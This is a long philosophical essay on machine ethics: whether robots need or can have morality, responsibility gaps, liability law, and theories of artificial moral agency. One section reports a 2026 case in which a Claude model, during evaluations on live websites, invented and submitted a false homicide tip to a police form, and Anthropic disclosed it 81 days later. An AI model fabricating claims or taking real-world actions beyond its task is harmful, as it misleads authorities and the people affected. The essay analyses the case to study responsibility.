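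Critics argue that a machine can work in a morally serious setting without having a moral role. They are answering some defenders' claim that moral machines are inevitable because robots are moving into hospitals, homes and armies. One of the critics' examples is a therapy dog in a care home, which needs training but which nobody expects to reason about ethics. Another is Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and warns the operator when a caller's speech and breathing suggest a heart attack. The operator decides what to do, even though lives may depend on the program.

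Fabio Fossa points out in the reply by Poulsen and colleagues that Corti is a poor test because it does only part of a job that a person completes. If a company automated the whole emergency service, the system would have to take over whatever moral work the operators do now. Legislators could forbid that. Otherwise, engineers could ignore the moral side of the job or try to build it in. The critics are right that people still have this choice, and Winfield agreed with them that explicit ethical agents were not inevitable. He also thought a moratorium was premature, since the only such agents in 2019 were a few laboratory prototypes.

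The argument from complexity is stronger. Engineers cannot predict every situation that a complicated robot will meet, so it may need some moral competence for the ones they missed. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would instead restrict where the robot operates. The designers of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, cannot predict its next move, but no move can hurt anyone. In later work Robbins called this approach envelopment. A dishwasher works inside a box, whereas a humanoid robot washing dishes at the sink might hit somebody. For driverless cars, the box would be a zone closed to pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers, with signs that the cars could read in any weather. Formosa and Ryan reply that everyone outside the zones would still be exposed to human drivers, who may be more dangerous than driverless cars, and that a person or an animal could still get into a zone.

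Erica Neely, one of Poulsen's co-authors, argued that general-purpose machines will end up in many kinds of situations, some of them moral, and that a person cannot step in every time. Such machines were a prediction when she wrote, but companies now sell language-model agents that use websites and write messages on their users' behalf, and nobody can list everything an agent will find on the web. Restricting the setting is still the best answer for a machine with a narrow job, but it removes most of what makes a general-purpose agent useful, so this objection is now much weaker.

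The critics say that preventing harm is a matter of safety, and that ethics covers much more than safety. In their examples, a lift door needs a sensor rather than a conscience, and people keep chainsaws out of nurseries. Keith Miller and two colleagues argued similarly that Winfield's rescue robot needed to be more capable, not more ethical. A faster robot would have rescued more often, but speed alone would not have given it a consistent way to choose between two equal dangers.

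Formosa and Ryan describe three situations in which a safe design is not enough. A robot may allow harm by doing nothing, it may have to weigh one person's safety against another's, or safety may conflict with another value, as when a patient refuses medicine. The Andersons add that the right action can do some harm. A robot looking after a small child might have to push him over to keep him out of the path of a car. Adam Poulsen would combine safety with ethical choice. He describes a self-driving wheelchair that respects an impatient user's independence by letting her take over the steering and speed, but takes control back if she is about to hit something.

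Alejandro Rosas, also in the group, thought that the care robots of the time did not need moral reasoning. Their programmers could work out what ethics required and write it as rules of the form "if the facts are *p*, do *x*". He thought driverless cars should handle moral dilemmas the same way, by doing what the law demands. This is a good defence of the critics' position wherever somebody has foreseen the facts and the law covers them. He expected it to fail once machines could learn about any subject and move about freely.

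Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt that moral machines would earn more public trust. People feel betrayed when a friend lets them down but only disappointed when a machine does, so they rely on machines rather than trust them. Engineers who say that robots need morality because they are unpredictable can hardly present the same robots as trustworthy. An algorithm that outsiders can inspect, or a certified development process, would give the public better grounds for confidence. Formosa and Ryan concede much of this. They accept that a machine with more discretion is harder to predict, and that a care robot that weighed values might deceive a patient with dementia to get her to take her medicine. They conclude that trust counts neither for nor against moral machines in general, which does not rebut the objection.

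The critics are less convincing about misuse. Some writers hope that a moral robot would refuse to help a burglar, and the critics object that good and bad uses are often hard to tell apart. They imagine a woman who has been drinking at home when her partner becomes violent. She runs to her car, but it will not start because its breathalyser has detected alcohol. That car has no moral reasoning and follows a single rule, so it fails for the same reason as the hospital robot that keeps the fire door shut. Formosa and Ryan think a machine that could consider the woman's danger might do better. But such a machine might also believe a drunk driver who invents an emergency, so the example supports moral reasoning only in a machine that judges such claims well.

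A few enthusiasts predict that machines will be better at morality than people because they would be impartial and never tire. The critics reply that nobody could confirm this without a known standard of moral truth, and that moral judgement may require emotions. Formosa and Ryan make the narrower claim that a self-driving car could act better than a driver in the instant before a crash, because the driver reacts by instinct while the car might have time to consider the lives at stake. This could be true even if philosophers never agreed on the nature of moral truth. The critics also fear that people who hand moral decisions to machines will lose the skill of making them. Formosa and Ryan accept this as a reason to limit what people hand over, and suggest that machines could advise people when there is time to deliberate.

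The remaining reason for building moral machines is that doing so teaches people about morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that people do not reason by ethical theory, so a machine built on theory reveals little about them. Formosa and Ryan cite the Andersons' medical principle, which the Andersons claim nobody had stated before. The dispute matters little for the moratorium, because researchers can learn from a robot in a laboratory without selling it.

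### The responsibility gap

Ethics can bind people instead of robots only if some person can fairly be held responsible for what a robot does. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines undermine this condition. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because one of them understands the machine and can control it. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory changes its behaviour in response to what it encounters, so it may do something that nobody intended or could have foreseen. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to hold the maker or the operator responsible for that.

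Another philosopher, Robert Sparrow, reached a similar conclusion about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose a weapon that selects its own targets kills soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned that it could make mistakes, and the officer who sent it did not order the attack and could not have predicted it. Punishing the machine makes no sense if it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for such deaths, and he concluded that armies should not use these weapons. A year earlier, Asaro had noted that armies deliberately kept a person involved in deciding what a system fires at, and that growing complexity would bring pressure to automate that decision too.

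Formosa and Ryan treat the gap as a practical problem that regulation or convention can fill. They borrow a comparison with dogs, whose owners are responsible for what they do without controlling every movement. The comparison counters part of Matthias's argument. An owner who cannot predict when a dog will bite still knows that dogs bite, and a company that releases a learning machine knows that it will sometimes behave unexpectedly. People can fairly blame the company for testing or supervising the machine too little, even if the company did not intend the result. They have less reason to blame a company that took every reasonable precaution, so the gap remains in those cases.

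The law can still make that company pay. Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, an injured person has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Software counts as a product, including AI systems. When a court decides whether a product was defective, it has to consider how the product's ability to keep learning after its sale affects it. Under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes, which comes close to covering Matthias's case. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court may presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

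Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring their laws into line, and the new rules apply only to products that reach the market after that date, so it will be some time before courts show how the rules work for robots. Part of the gap may reopen because a manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although states may restrict this defence. The directive also covers only certain kinds of damage, chiefly death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. A robot that treats patients unfairly or lies about them may cause none of these.

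Compensation is also different from blame. Formosa and Ryan discuss a proposal to make all users of driverless cars pay a tax or buy insurance to cover the people the cars injure. A bereaved family would receive money but might still want someone punished. The philosopher John Danaher calls the lack of anyone who deserves that punishment a retribution gap. Some accidents are nobody's fault, and punishing somebody to satisfy the family would then be unjust. Sparrow's argument is harder to answer this way, because he thought that someone must be accountable for killing in war, and compensation does not make anyone accountable.

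### A false tip to the police

A 2026 case shows how responsibility worked when a model did something its makers had not intended. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the page gave no description of the killer. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

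Anthropic answered for the tip as a company, but late. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that it informed the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent the tip. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until then. They found it among the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that no investigator had received it. They called the delay "unacceptable".

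Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) two days after it told the police. The paper lists the false tip among several kinds of unintended action, some of them on other government websites. The company judged that the cases had minimal impact. It notified each agency, said it was changing its training, and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

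This was hardly a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. Nobody intended the tip, but a model told to perform tasks on random live pages was likely to fill in a form sooner or later, and its makers could have foreseen that submitting some forms has real consequences. People could therefore identify who was at fault, but only because Anthropic found the tip and reported it. The police had not noticed it, so they could not have complained. Liability without fault would not have helped, because the tip injured nobody and damaged no property, so the European rules would have given nobody a claim even if they had applied. Keeping responsibility with people depends on records of what machines do and on prompt disclosure, as well as on a rule about who pays.

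Turning off the internet was a form of envelopment that suits a test but not an agent whose job is to use the web. Engineers could instruct such an agent not to submit forms, but then it couldn't book an appointment or renew a library book. If they instead listed the forms it may submit, it would soon meet a harmless one that nobody had listed. The facts against sending this tip were that it was false and could have misled detectives and raised a family's hopes. Whoever has to answer for an agent has good reason to want it to respond to facts like these. Deciding who answers does not determine how the agent should recognise such facts, or how much weight it should give them when they conflict with its task.

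## Whether machines can be moral agents

People who deny that machines can be moral agents usually draw a conclusion about robot ethics as well. Their objection is an argument with two premises:

1. Only a moral agent can have an ethics.
2. Robots are not moral agents.

If both are true, a robot's ethics is at most a set of instructions. Suppose a robot holds the lift for a man on crutches. According to the argument, its designers were considerate, but the robot is no more considerate than a wheelchair ramp, because it does what they built it to do.

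The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender of robot ethics has to reject at least one of them. Most of the debate is about the second premise, and much of it concerns what a moral agent is. *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (Behdadi and Munthe 2020) divides the answers into two groups. On the standard view, a moral agent must be rational, have free will or autonomy, and be conscious, in the sense that there is something it is like to be that agent. On the functional view, a moral agent only has to behave and react in certain ways, which defenders of the standard view treat as evidence of an inner life.

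### Beliefs, desires and designers

The philosopher Deborah Johnson is one of the main defenders of the standard view. Her *Computer systems* (2006) sets out five conditions that behaviour must meet to count as action and so be open to moral judgement. The agent must have mental states (beliefs, desires and what she calls an "intending to act"). It must do something with its body. The mental states must cause the movement, the movement must have an effect, and the effect must fall on someone it can help or harm.

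Computers meet four of these conditions fairly easily. When a computer sends a signal that switches off a life-support machine, the signal is a physical event, a state inside the computer causes it, and a patient suffers the effect. In Johnson's view, the computer lacks mental states, above all the intention to act. She imagines two men, John and Jack, who both believe that a woman, Mary, is about to do something reprehensible. Both want to stop her and have a gun within reach. John shoots and Jack does not. Their beliefs and desires are the same, so the difference is that John formed an intention to shoot, which Johnson traces to his freedom.

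Functionalists reply that a state counts as a belief or a desire because of what it does. A delivery robot that registers a locked door and therefore takes another corridor has a state that functions as a belief. Johnson objects that this only stretches the word "mental". Even if she is right, her case then depends on her argument about freedom, which is weaker. She describes human freedom as non-deterministic and somewhat mysterious, and Behdadi and Munthe point out that this exposes her account of human agency to the usual objections to free will. Some learning machines may be non-deterministic too. Johnson answers that nobody can know whether they are free in the way people are. She concludes that machines can never be moral agents, but it follows from her answer only that nobody knows whether they can be.

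Johnson also argues that machines carry their designers' intentions. In one of her examples, a child steps on a landmine years after a battle and dies. The designer meant the mine to explode under pressure and soldiers meant it to lie in that field, and these intentions explain the death even though nobody meant to kill that child. She thinks the same is true of a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them, and learns better ways of getting in. Its designer and user may no longer know exactly how it works, but they took that risk when they made and released it. In her view, the program always acts together with them.

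Critics reply that people also owe much of their character to others, so if being shaped by other people's choices ruled out moral agency, no human would be a moral agent. Thomas Powers, whom Behdadi and Munthe quote, compares a child's DNA to its software and hardware, and its upbringing to instructions from outside. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, defends a more careful version of Johnson's point. Gudmunsen argues that moral agents must respond to moral reasons and be autonomous, and that designed systems can rarely do both, because a system that gets its moral views from its designers is deferring to them. Some kinds of design might avoid this problem, but Gudmunsen thinks the most promising method is to let artificial agents evolve.

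Language models are a hard case for both sides. Developers shape a model's dispositions by choosing examples and rewarding the answers they want, rather than by writing the dispositions line by line. This is closer to bringing up a child than to designing the landmine's trigger. But developers have far more control than any parent, since they can repeat the training until they are satisfied with the result and change the model again afterwards.

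Johnson's argument is more convincing as an account of who should be held responsible for what a machine does. When Claude sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police, Anthropic had trained the model and set the task. Asking whose intentions lay behind the tip would have led to the people who could prevent another one.

### Machines that feel nothing

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. It cries at sad films without feeling sad. In *Moral zombies*, Carissa Véliz (2021) asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent. It might give to charity or betray a friend, but it would never feel pity or guilt. Véliz thinks algorithms partly resemble zombies, because they make decisions that matter to people and there is no good evidence that they feel anything.

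She argues that neither is a moral agent, because a moral agent acts for moral reasons. The fact that an action would hurt someone can be an agent's reason only if the agent understands what is bad about being hurt, which takes some experience of pain. The pain need not be of the same kind, since a person who has never given birth can feel for a woman in labour. But a robot that offers to carry someone's shopping does not know what aching arms feel like, so the person's difficulty is an instruction to it rather than a reason. The robot's "values" are items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights.

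Véliz concludes that Moor's explicit ethical agents, which weigh moral considerations without needing to be conscious, are not a separate category, because any machine that could really do what he describes would be a full ethical agent. If she is right, researchers in machine ethics cannot build the intermediate kind of agent they hoped to build.

Véliz also predicts that a machine that feels nothing will make moral mistakes, because it can follow only proxies for moral reasons. A programmer who wants a robot not to cause suffering might tell it not to make people cry, and the robot would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer can add an exception for vaccines, but Véliz expects the robot to go wrong again in the next case that nobody foresaw.

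Gudmunsen answers that people are good at recognising moral agents without knowing whether others are conscious, so consciousness cannot be a condition of moral agency. The thesis calls this the Epistemic Challenge. One objection is that people do know that other people are conscious. Gudmunsen therefore limits the challenge to non-humans, whose consciousness is much harder to establish. Gudmunsen thinks this also answers the objection that a concept may have conditions nobody can easily verify. That is doubtful, because people recognised gold by its colour and weight long before anyone knew that its atomic number makes it gold. Consciousness could likewise be essential to moral agency even if nobody checks for it.

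A better reply is that a machine might know that pain counts against an action without knowing what pain feels like. Many moral reasons also do not depend on pain. If a landlord promised a tenant two weeks' notice and gave two days, a machine could recognise the broken promise from the letters. Véliz would answer that recognising a broken promise is not enough to make the machine act morally. She follows the philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs alone do not move anyone to act morally, and she thinks a being without feelings has nothing else to move it. But engineers can connect a machine's verdicts to its actions without giving it feelings. The remaining dispute is whether a machine that reliably acts on such verdicts values anything. Véliz thinks it does not, and regards talk of a machine's "drives" as merely figurative.

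Part of her case is out of date. She wrote in 2021 that people can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons and can only program it. People now argue with language models every day, and the models often change their answers. The models may only be imitating persuasion, but the way people communicate with a machine no longer shows whether they are giving it a reason or an instruction.

Véliz's discussion of psychopaths remains relevant to such models. Psychopaths can be highly intelligent and talk about moral arguments, but they feel no remorse and, in her view, do not grasp moral reasons as reasons. They do feel pain, so sentience cannot be sufficient for moral agency, and Véliz claims only that it is necessary. She cites evidence that psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous. This correlation doesn't show that a being must feel pain to care about it. But the example of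 psychopaths is a good reason not to treat fluent moral talk as proof of moral understanding.

The philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser raise a similar objection about acting for the right reasons. Suppose two people each return a lost wallet, one because the owner needs the money and the other because a camera is watching. Both do the right thing, but only the first does it for the right reason. According to Behdadi and Munthe, the three philosophers argued in a 2015 paper that a robot could make decisions as good as a person's, or better, and still never make them for the right reasons, because it would lack consciousness, practical wisdom, and the intuitions people use when adjusting their principles and judgements to fit together.

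Behdadi and Munthe answer that the claim that machines lack practical wisdom assumes what it should prove. If practical wisdom consists of dispositions, such as noticing what matters in a situation and changing one's mind when the facts change, a machine might have them. They admit that the appeal to consciousness is harder to dismiss. Suppose two people return a lost wallet, one of them only because a camera is watching. The result is the same for the owner, but their reasons matter to anyone who wants to know what each would do without the camera. That can be important even if nobody intends to praise or blame them.

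### Moral judgement as something personal

Robert Sparrow argued that armies should not use weapons that select their own targets. He later made a broader argument about machines and ethics in *Why machines cannot be moral* (Sparrow, 2021), which draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita's view that ethics is personal in a way that science is not.

Sparrow's main example is a man called Adam, whose father is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors stop treatment, the father will die and his organs could save three people. If they do everything they can, he will probably live for another decade with a reduced quality of life. Adam cannot decide, so he consults an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with professional ethicists. He does what it suggests and sleeps well that night.

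Sparrow expects readers to find Adam's thinking shallow when he relies on an app for a moral decision. They would not say the same of Brian, who uses an app to calculate a mortgage, or Charles, who relies on a mechanic to diagnose his car. Anyone with the right skills could solve Brian's problem for him, but Adam has to make his own decision because, if he comes to think it was wrong, the remorse will be his and not the app's.

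According to Sparrow, moral advice also depends on who gives it. The same sentence can be profound when it comes from someone whose life gives it weight and banal when printed on a tea towel. A machine has no such life behind its words, and no face or body to show whether it means them. Nobody can make sense of the idea that guilt could blight a machine's life, either. Sparrow concludes that a machine cannot be ethical, because none of its decisions are decisions *for it*.

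Dane Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, changes the example so that Adam has an AI companion, Hal, that has observed him long enough to predict most of his choices. Time is running out and Adam cannot decide. Nobody knows his father better than he does, and Hal knows Adam best. He takes Hal's advice, aware that he remains responsible. Gogoshin does not think this Adam deserves criticism. She adds that someone might read a message on a tea towel, think it over and try to live by it, without knowing who put it there.

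She also points out that most wrongdoing comes from people being selfish, impulsive or inattentive, not from failing to solve a dilemma. It is not clear that machines would share these failings. Remorse may help people behave better, but there could be other ways for an agent to notice what matters morally and be moved by it.

Hal is a good adviser mainly because it can predict what Adam would want. If Adam were cruel, the same ability would help him be cruel more consistently. Gogoshin accepts that Hal may have no values of its own, and concludes only that she sees no reason yet to exclude machines like it from future moral agency. Sparrow's argument is also more limited than his title suggests, because it is strongest against machines that give moral advice. A care robot can let a patient sleep through a minor reminder without anyone accepting it as a moral authority. Sparrow grants that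 a machine's choices can show people more or less respect, but he insists that the ethics involved belongs to designers and users, who have to answer for what the machine does.

### An argument from the halting problem

In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024), Massimo Passamonti looks to mathematics for a limit on what machines can do. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose someone wrote a checker that could. A second program could then apply the checker to its own code, run for ever if the result is "stops", and stop if the result is "runs for ever". The checker would therefore be wrong about this second program.

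Passamonti applies this to machines that learn their moral principles from data. In his example, a drone is on its way to destroy enemy aircraft when civilians gather near the target. The drone has to decide whether to strike or abort, in keeping with its commitments to destroy military targets, minimise collateral damage and respect international law. No checking machine can guarantee that the drone will always reach a decision. If it does not, it will continue on its course and strike without having decided to. Passamonti thinks a moral agent must be able to decide in all circumstances and in time, so he concludes the drone is not one.

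Turing's result does not support this conclusion. It rules out a checker that can determine for every program whether it will stop, but engineers can prove that many particular programs always stop. They can also give a program a time limit, so the drone could abort the strike if it had not reached a verdict within ten seconds. Machines do sometimes fail to settle on an action. Winfield's rescue robot turned back and forth between two robots in danger, but it completed its calculation every half second, so the halting problem did not cause its failure.

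Passamonti's standard would exclude people as well, so it cannot show that machines lack something people have. He writes that a human operator "would always decide on a new action", but gives no argument for this, and people do freeze or hesitate until it is too late. If human reasoning is a kind of computation, Turing's result applies to it too. If it is something else, it still isn't guaranteed to produce a decision every time.

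### Whether full moral agents would be welcome

Even if engineers could build full moral agents, they might have good reasons not to. The philosopher Ryan Tonkens argued in 2009 that building a moral agent of the kind Immanuel Kant described would violate Kant's own ethics. For Kant, a moral agent is rational and free, acts on principles it gives itself, and must be treated as an end in itself, never merely as a means.

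Jeffrey White's *Autonomous Reboot* presents Tonkens's argument as a dilemma. If engineers fail to make the machine free, it is not a Kantian moral agent. If they succeed, they have created a being with dignity in order to use it as a tool. It would deserve rights like a human's and would be free to act immorally. Tonkens assumed that machine ethicists wanted neither result, and concluded that they should look for another ethics to build into machines.

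White takes the opposite view, that Kantian ethics requires people to create fully autonomous machines and admit them to the moral community. A less ambitious reply is that Kant forbids treating a person *merely* as a means. Parents who hope a child will keep them company in old age do the child no wrong if they also let it live its own life. Engineers could perhaps create a free machine in the same spirit, but a company could hardly sell it to customers. Tonkens's argument is therefore a good objection to manufacturing Kantian agents as products, but not to building a machine that takes moral reasons into account without being free in Kant's sense.

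Frodo Podschwadek (2017), in *Do androids dream of normative endorsement?*, discusses the idea that machine ethicists should aim to build agents that deserve praise. He imagines a maintenance robot, MU14, at a military facility. A drunk, bad-tempered colleague, Frank, is blocking a doorway. MU14 believes that tasering Frank would clear the way but would be wrong. To deserve praise for leaving him alone, MU14 must also believe that it is good to be guided by this moral judgement for its own sake, and not just to avoid being punished or dismantled.

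A robot that can endorse its moral beliefs in this way can also reject them, and it may soon have grounds to do so, because moral rules are incomplete and can conflict. Engineers might try to prevent this by keeping the robot from reflecting on its moral beliefs, but Podschwadek doubts that they could always do that without restricting the rest of its reasoning. If they succeeded, the robot would be good only in the sense that it performed its function well, as a sharp knife does.

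Podschwadek does not predict that all such robots would become amoral. Some might improve their rules, and society might accept the risk as it accepts the risk of flying. His claim that endorsing a reason requires the ability to reject it is open to question. People admire a woman who could not bring herself to betray a friend, and she can still consider an argument for betrayal and see what is wrong with it. A machine might likewise examine its moral reasons openly and still reliably keep them.

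Nobody knows how to guarantee that combination, however, so his warning matters in practice. A company that ranks human control above a model's autonomy, as Microsoft does in its draft code, has in effect chosen to build a tool. That is sensible for a product, but it gives up the aim of building a machine that deserves praise.

### Agency without a mind

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed the best-known functional account in 2004. They called it "mind-less morality". As Behdadi and Munthe set it out, an agent has to meet three conditions:

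- **Interactivity:** it interacts with its environment.
- **Autonomy:** it can change itself and its interactions without an immediate outside influence. Behdadi and Munthe call this "independence", since it is much weaker than what philosophers usually mean by autonomy.
- **Adaptability:** it can change how it does this in light of the results of its interactions.

Whether something meets the conditions for agency depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features an observer takes into account. A *moral* agent must also be able to cause moral good or evil.

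An ordinary thermostat is interactive because it measures the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off. It is not autonomous, since it changes only when the temperature does, and it is not adaptable, since it always follows the same rule. A thermostat with a clock and a learning program can lower the heating at night without any signal from the room, and start it earlier in the morning after people have turned it up several times, so it appears to meet all three conditions. If its new schedule leaves an elderly tenant cold and ill, it has also caused harm, and so would seem to be a moral agent.

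An engineer who reads the thermostat's code might conclude that the device does not adapt, because at that level of abstraction the program for changing the schedule is itself fixed. The tenant, who knows only how the thermostat behaves, sees it adapt.

A language-model agent meets the conditions more clearly. An agent that books travel reads web pages, acts on them, and takes many steps without a new instruction from the user. Its parameters usually stay fixed while it works, so it does not adapt at that level. But each result is added to the text it works from, so if a website rejects a form, the agent can fill it in differently the next time. An observer of its behaviour will see it adapting.

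Floridi and Sanders hold that such an agent can be accountable for an evil, meaning that it is the source of it, without being responsible for it, which requires the right mental states. They do not infer that anyone should blame the agent, but people can correct a harmful one by modifying it. *Artificial agents and their moral nature*, a later chapter on the same theory, likewise allows that artificial agents can be moral agents without free will, mental states or responsibility. The advantage of this view is that it takes account of what the machine contributed. Claude made up the false tip it sent, so the error was more than a breakdown like a printer jam.

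Véliz objects that being the source of harm does not make something a moral agent. A tornado does harm without being an agent, and she thinks calling something a moral agent means saying that it is responsible. Like van Wynsberghe and Robbins, she also fears that people will blame the machine instead of its makers. Floridi and Sanders give some grounds for this fear when they write that people can stop searching for a responsible individual once they accept that the source of an evil may not be human. But their theory does not require anyone to stop, so people could call Claude the source of the false tip and still hold Anthropic responsible.

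A bigger weakness for robot ethics is that none of the three conditions mentions moral considerations. A learning thermostat that ignores the tenant's health meets the conditions as well as one that protects it. Floridi and Sanders can reject the second premise of the objection, but only by calling many machines that have no ethics "moral agents".

### Degrees, appearances and practices

Asaro treats moral agency as a matter of degree, on a scale that runs from tools through children to adults. A seven-year-old may admit to breaking a window so that her brother does not get the blame. She acts on a moral reason, although adults do not hold her fully responsible. If agency comes in degrees, a robot could also have some of it, and the claim that robots are not moral agents would be too crude to settle whether they can have an ethics.

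Behdadi and Munthe discuss proposals to treat robots like dogs trained for particular tasks or, when they are very advanced, like children growing up. These comparisons work less well for language models. The best models can discuss promises and fairness more fluently than most children, but a child also minds when someone is angry with her, and grows into an adult who can answer for her actions. Because a language model may be far ahead of a child in one respect and far behind in another, it has no obvious place on a single scale. Courts and companies would need to assess each capacity separately.

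Linda Johansson proposed in 2010 that if a machine behaves as moral agents do, people should treat it *as if* it had the relevant mental states. According to Behdadi and Munthe, she accepts that a moral agent may need beliefs, desires and perhaps consciousness. But people cannot observe these states directly in each other and infer them from behaviour, so Johansson thinks they should apply the same test to machines. Behdadi and Munthe add that, as a matter of caution, it is better to include some machines that are not moral agents than to exclude one that is.

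Language models make this test much less reliable because their training data contains many human apologies and expressions of regret. A model could therefore write a convincing apology whether or not it had any state resembling regret. The apology is weak evidence of such a state, though it does not show that the state is absent. Sparrow goes further, claiming that no amount of output from a machine could remove the doubt. There are also risks on both sides of the argument from caution. Véliz points out that locking a robot in a cell would be only for show if it feels nothing, and would distract attention from the people who deserve blame.

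Behdadi and Munthe would ask how far machines should take part in practices that normally assume moral agency, instead of asking what a moral agent is. They found that writers used the term in so many ways that their disagreements were often not about the same thing. Under their approach, a hospital could ask whether its drug-dispensing robot should explain its decisions, accept corrections from nurses, make promises to patients or take the blame for mistakes. It could reasonably answer yes to the first two and no to the last.

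Véliz finds this unsatisfying because, she says, people have practical reasons for asking whether machines are moral agents. If machines are not, someone else has to take responsibility. Her question still arises within the new approach, since the hospital can hardly decide whether to punish a robot without asking whether it can suffer. Behdadi and Munthe would still discuss consciousness and independence, but only where a particular practice makes them relevant.

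Any rule for excluding machines may also exclude people. A rule that requires the capacity for remorse would exclude psychopaths as well as robots. One that requires only a clear explanation of one's reasons would admit many chatbots and exclude some people with intellectual disabilities. This problem is most serious if a single rule has to cover every practice. A hospital can ask for clear explanations from whoever dispenses drugs without making such explanations a condition of belonging to the moral community.

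### Having an ethics without deserving blame

Considering the practices separately shows that "moral agent" is ambiguous in the original objection. The best arguments for the second premise show, at most, that robots are not *full* moral agents. The conclusion follows only if the first premise is also about full moral agents, which would mean that only a being that can fairly receive praise or blame can have an ethics. The case of the child who owned up to breaking the window gives us reason to doubt this, because she already has some ethics before anyone holds her fully responsible.

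The Andersons made a similar distinction in a 2007 passage that Behdadi and Munthe quote. They thought that a machine could do the right thing and justify it by an acceptable principle without having the free will and intentionality that responsibility requires. Behdadi and Munthe object that people normally hold a moral agent responsible for the wrong it does, and that someone who separates moral agency from responsibility may find that nobody is to blame. But this is a problem only for those who call the machine a moral agent. A defender of robot ethics can instead say that the machine responds to moral reasons and that people are responsible for what it does.

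Many of the arguments against machine agency leave open the possibility that a robot could respond to morally relevant facts without being a full moral agent. A robot that lacks the freedom Johnson requires and the remorse Sparrow requires may still open a fire door because people are in danger behind it. Its designers' intentions may explain what it does, but they may have intended it to respond to such facts. Patients may have good reason not to treat it as a wise friend, but that does not prevent it from weighing their interests. Tonkens and Podschwadek give engineers reasons to stop short of full agency, as a defender of this limited robot ethics proposes to do.

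Véliz's argument and the claim that a machine never acts for the right reasons are harder to dismiss. If they are correct, the danger behind the fire door triggers a more elaborate instruction but is never the robot's reason for acting, whether or not anyone proposes to blame robots. A defender of machine moral agency has to show that a machine can recognise moral reasons, and act on them in situations its makers did not foresee, without feeling what makes them matter. Véliz expects machines to fail in those situations because they rely on proxies, and researchers can test whether they fail.

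## The case that responding to moral reasons is enough

Perhaps a machine can have an ethics without feeling anything or deserving blame, as long as it responds to moral reasons. The philosopher Seth Lazar defends this position in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026). He defines "normative competence" as the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons. Moral competence is the part that concerns moral reasons, and the rest concerns other reasons, such as social norms, which also matter to a robot that shares a lift or a queue with people.

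Lazar distinguishes analytical competence, the ability to recognise and understand reasons and so know which actions they support, from practical competence, the disposition to take those actions. A man can know that he ought to admit a mistake and still keep quiet, and his neighbour can comfort a crying stranger without being able to explain why that was right. Most of the evidence from Lazar's research group concerns analytical competence. He admits that people who want to behave better do not usually start with a doctorate in moral philosophy, and describes the idea that understanding will help with conduct as a bet.

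Until about the middle of 2022, he thought the technical field of machine ethics was mostly a waste of time, because no machine came close to perceiving a situation in moral terms. Conversations with the first version of ChatGPT changed his mind.

### Why a list of rules runs out

Lazar's argument starts from the number of situations a general-purpose agent can meet. Just 20 yes-or-no facts that matter to a decision can combine in more than a million ways, and an agent that handles someone's messages, money and bookings will meet far more than 20. Nobody can write a rule for every combination. Any written rules will be incomplete and ambiguous, so something has to interpret them. If people reviewed each action themselves, they would lose most of the benefit of having an agent, so the interpreting has to be automatic. Whatever does it must be able to recognise the reasons that bear on the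 case.

A defender of rules might add a rule that the agent must stop and ask whenever no other rule clearly applies. This helps with gaps the agent notices. But a rule does clearly apply to the hospital robot at the fire door, so the robot would need some grasp of that rule's purpose to see that it should ask.

Some engineers hope to avoid the problem by putting controls around the agent, such as a second program that checks its outputs and blocks dangerous ones. Lazar answers that the second program then has to make the moral judgement. A filter would need considerable moral competence to let through library renewals while stopping false tips to the police, though it would need none to block every web form. Engineers can also restrict what agents do or where they work, as van Wynsberghe and Robbins recommend. Lazar accepts that this is possible but thinks it gives up much of the agents'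 value and will become harder as they grow more capable.

This argument allows for fixed prohibitions but holds that they are not enough on their own. Lazar agrees that nobody needs a subtle understanding of morality to see that the most obvious one, a ban on killing all humans, is right. But he doubts that the dangerous choices will be so plain. Every action available to an agent might carry some small risk of catastrophe, and the agent would then have to weigh tiny chances of enormous harm against likely but ordinary harms. A fixed rule is still useful for the blatant cases, because people can check whether the agent followed it and nobody can argue the agent out of it.

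The case also does not depend on consciousness. Lazar presumes that today's models feel nothing, and asks whether their moral judgements might be a counterexample to sentimentalism, the family of theories that base moral judgement on feeling. The case does not require anyone to blame a machine either. In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar explain that when they say what a model ought to do, they mean that its failure to do so could justify blaming its user or developer.

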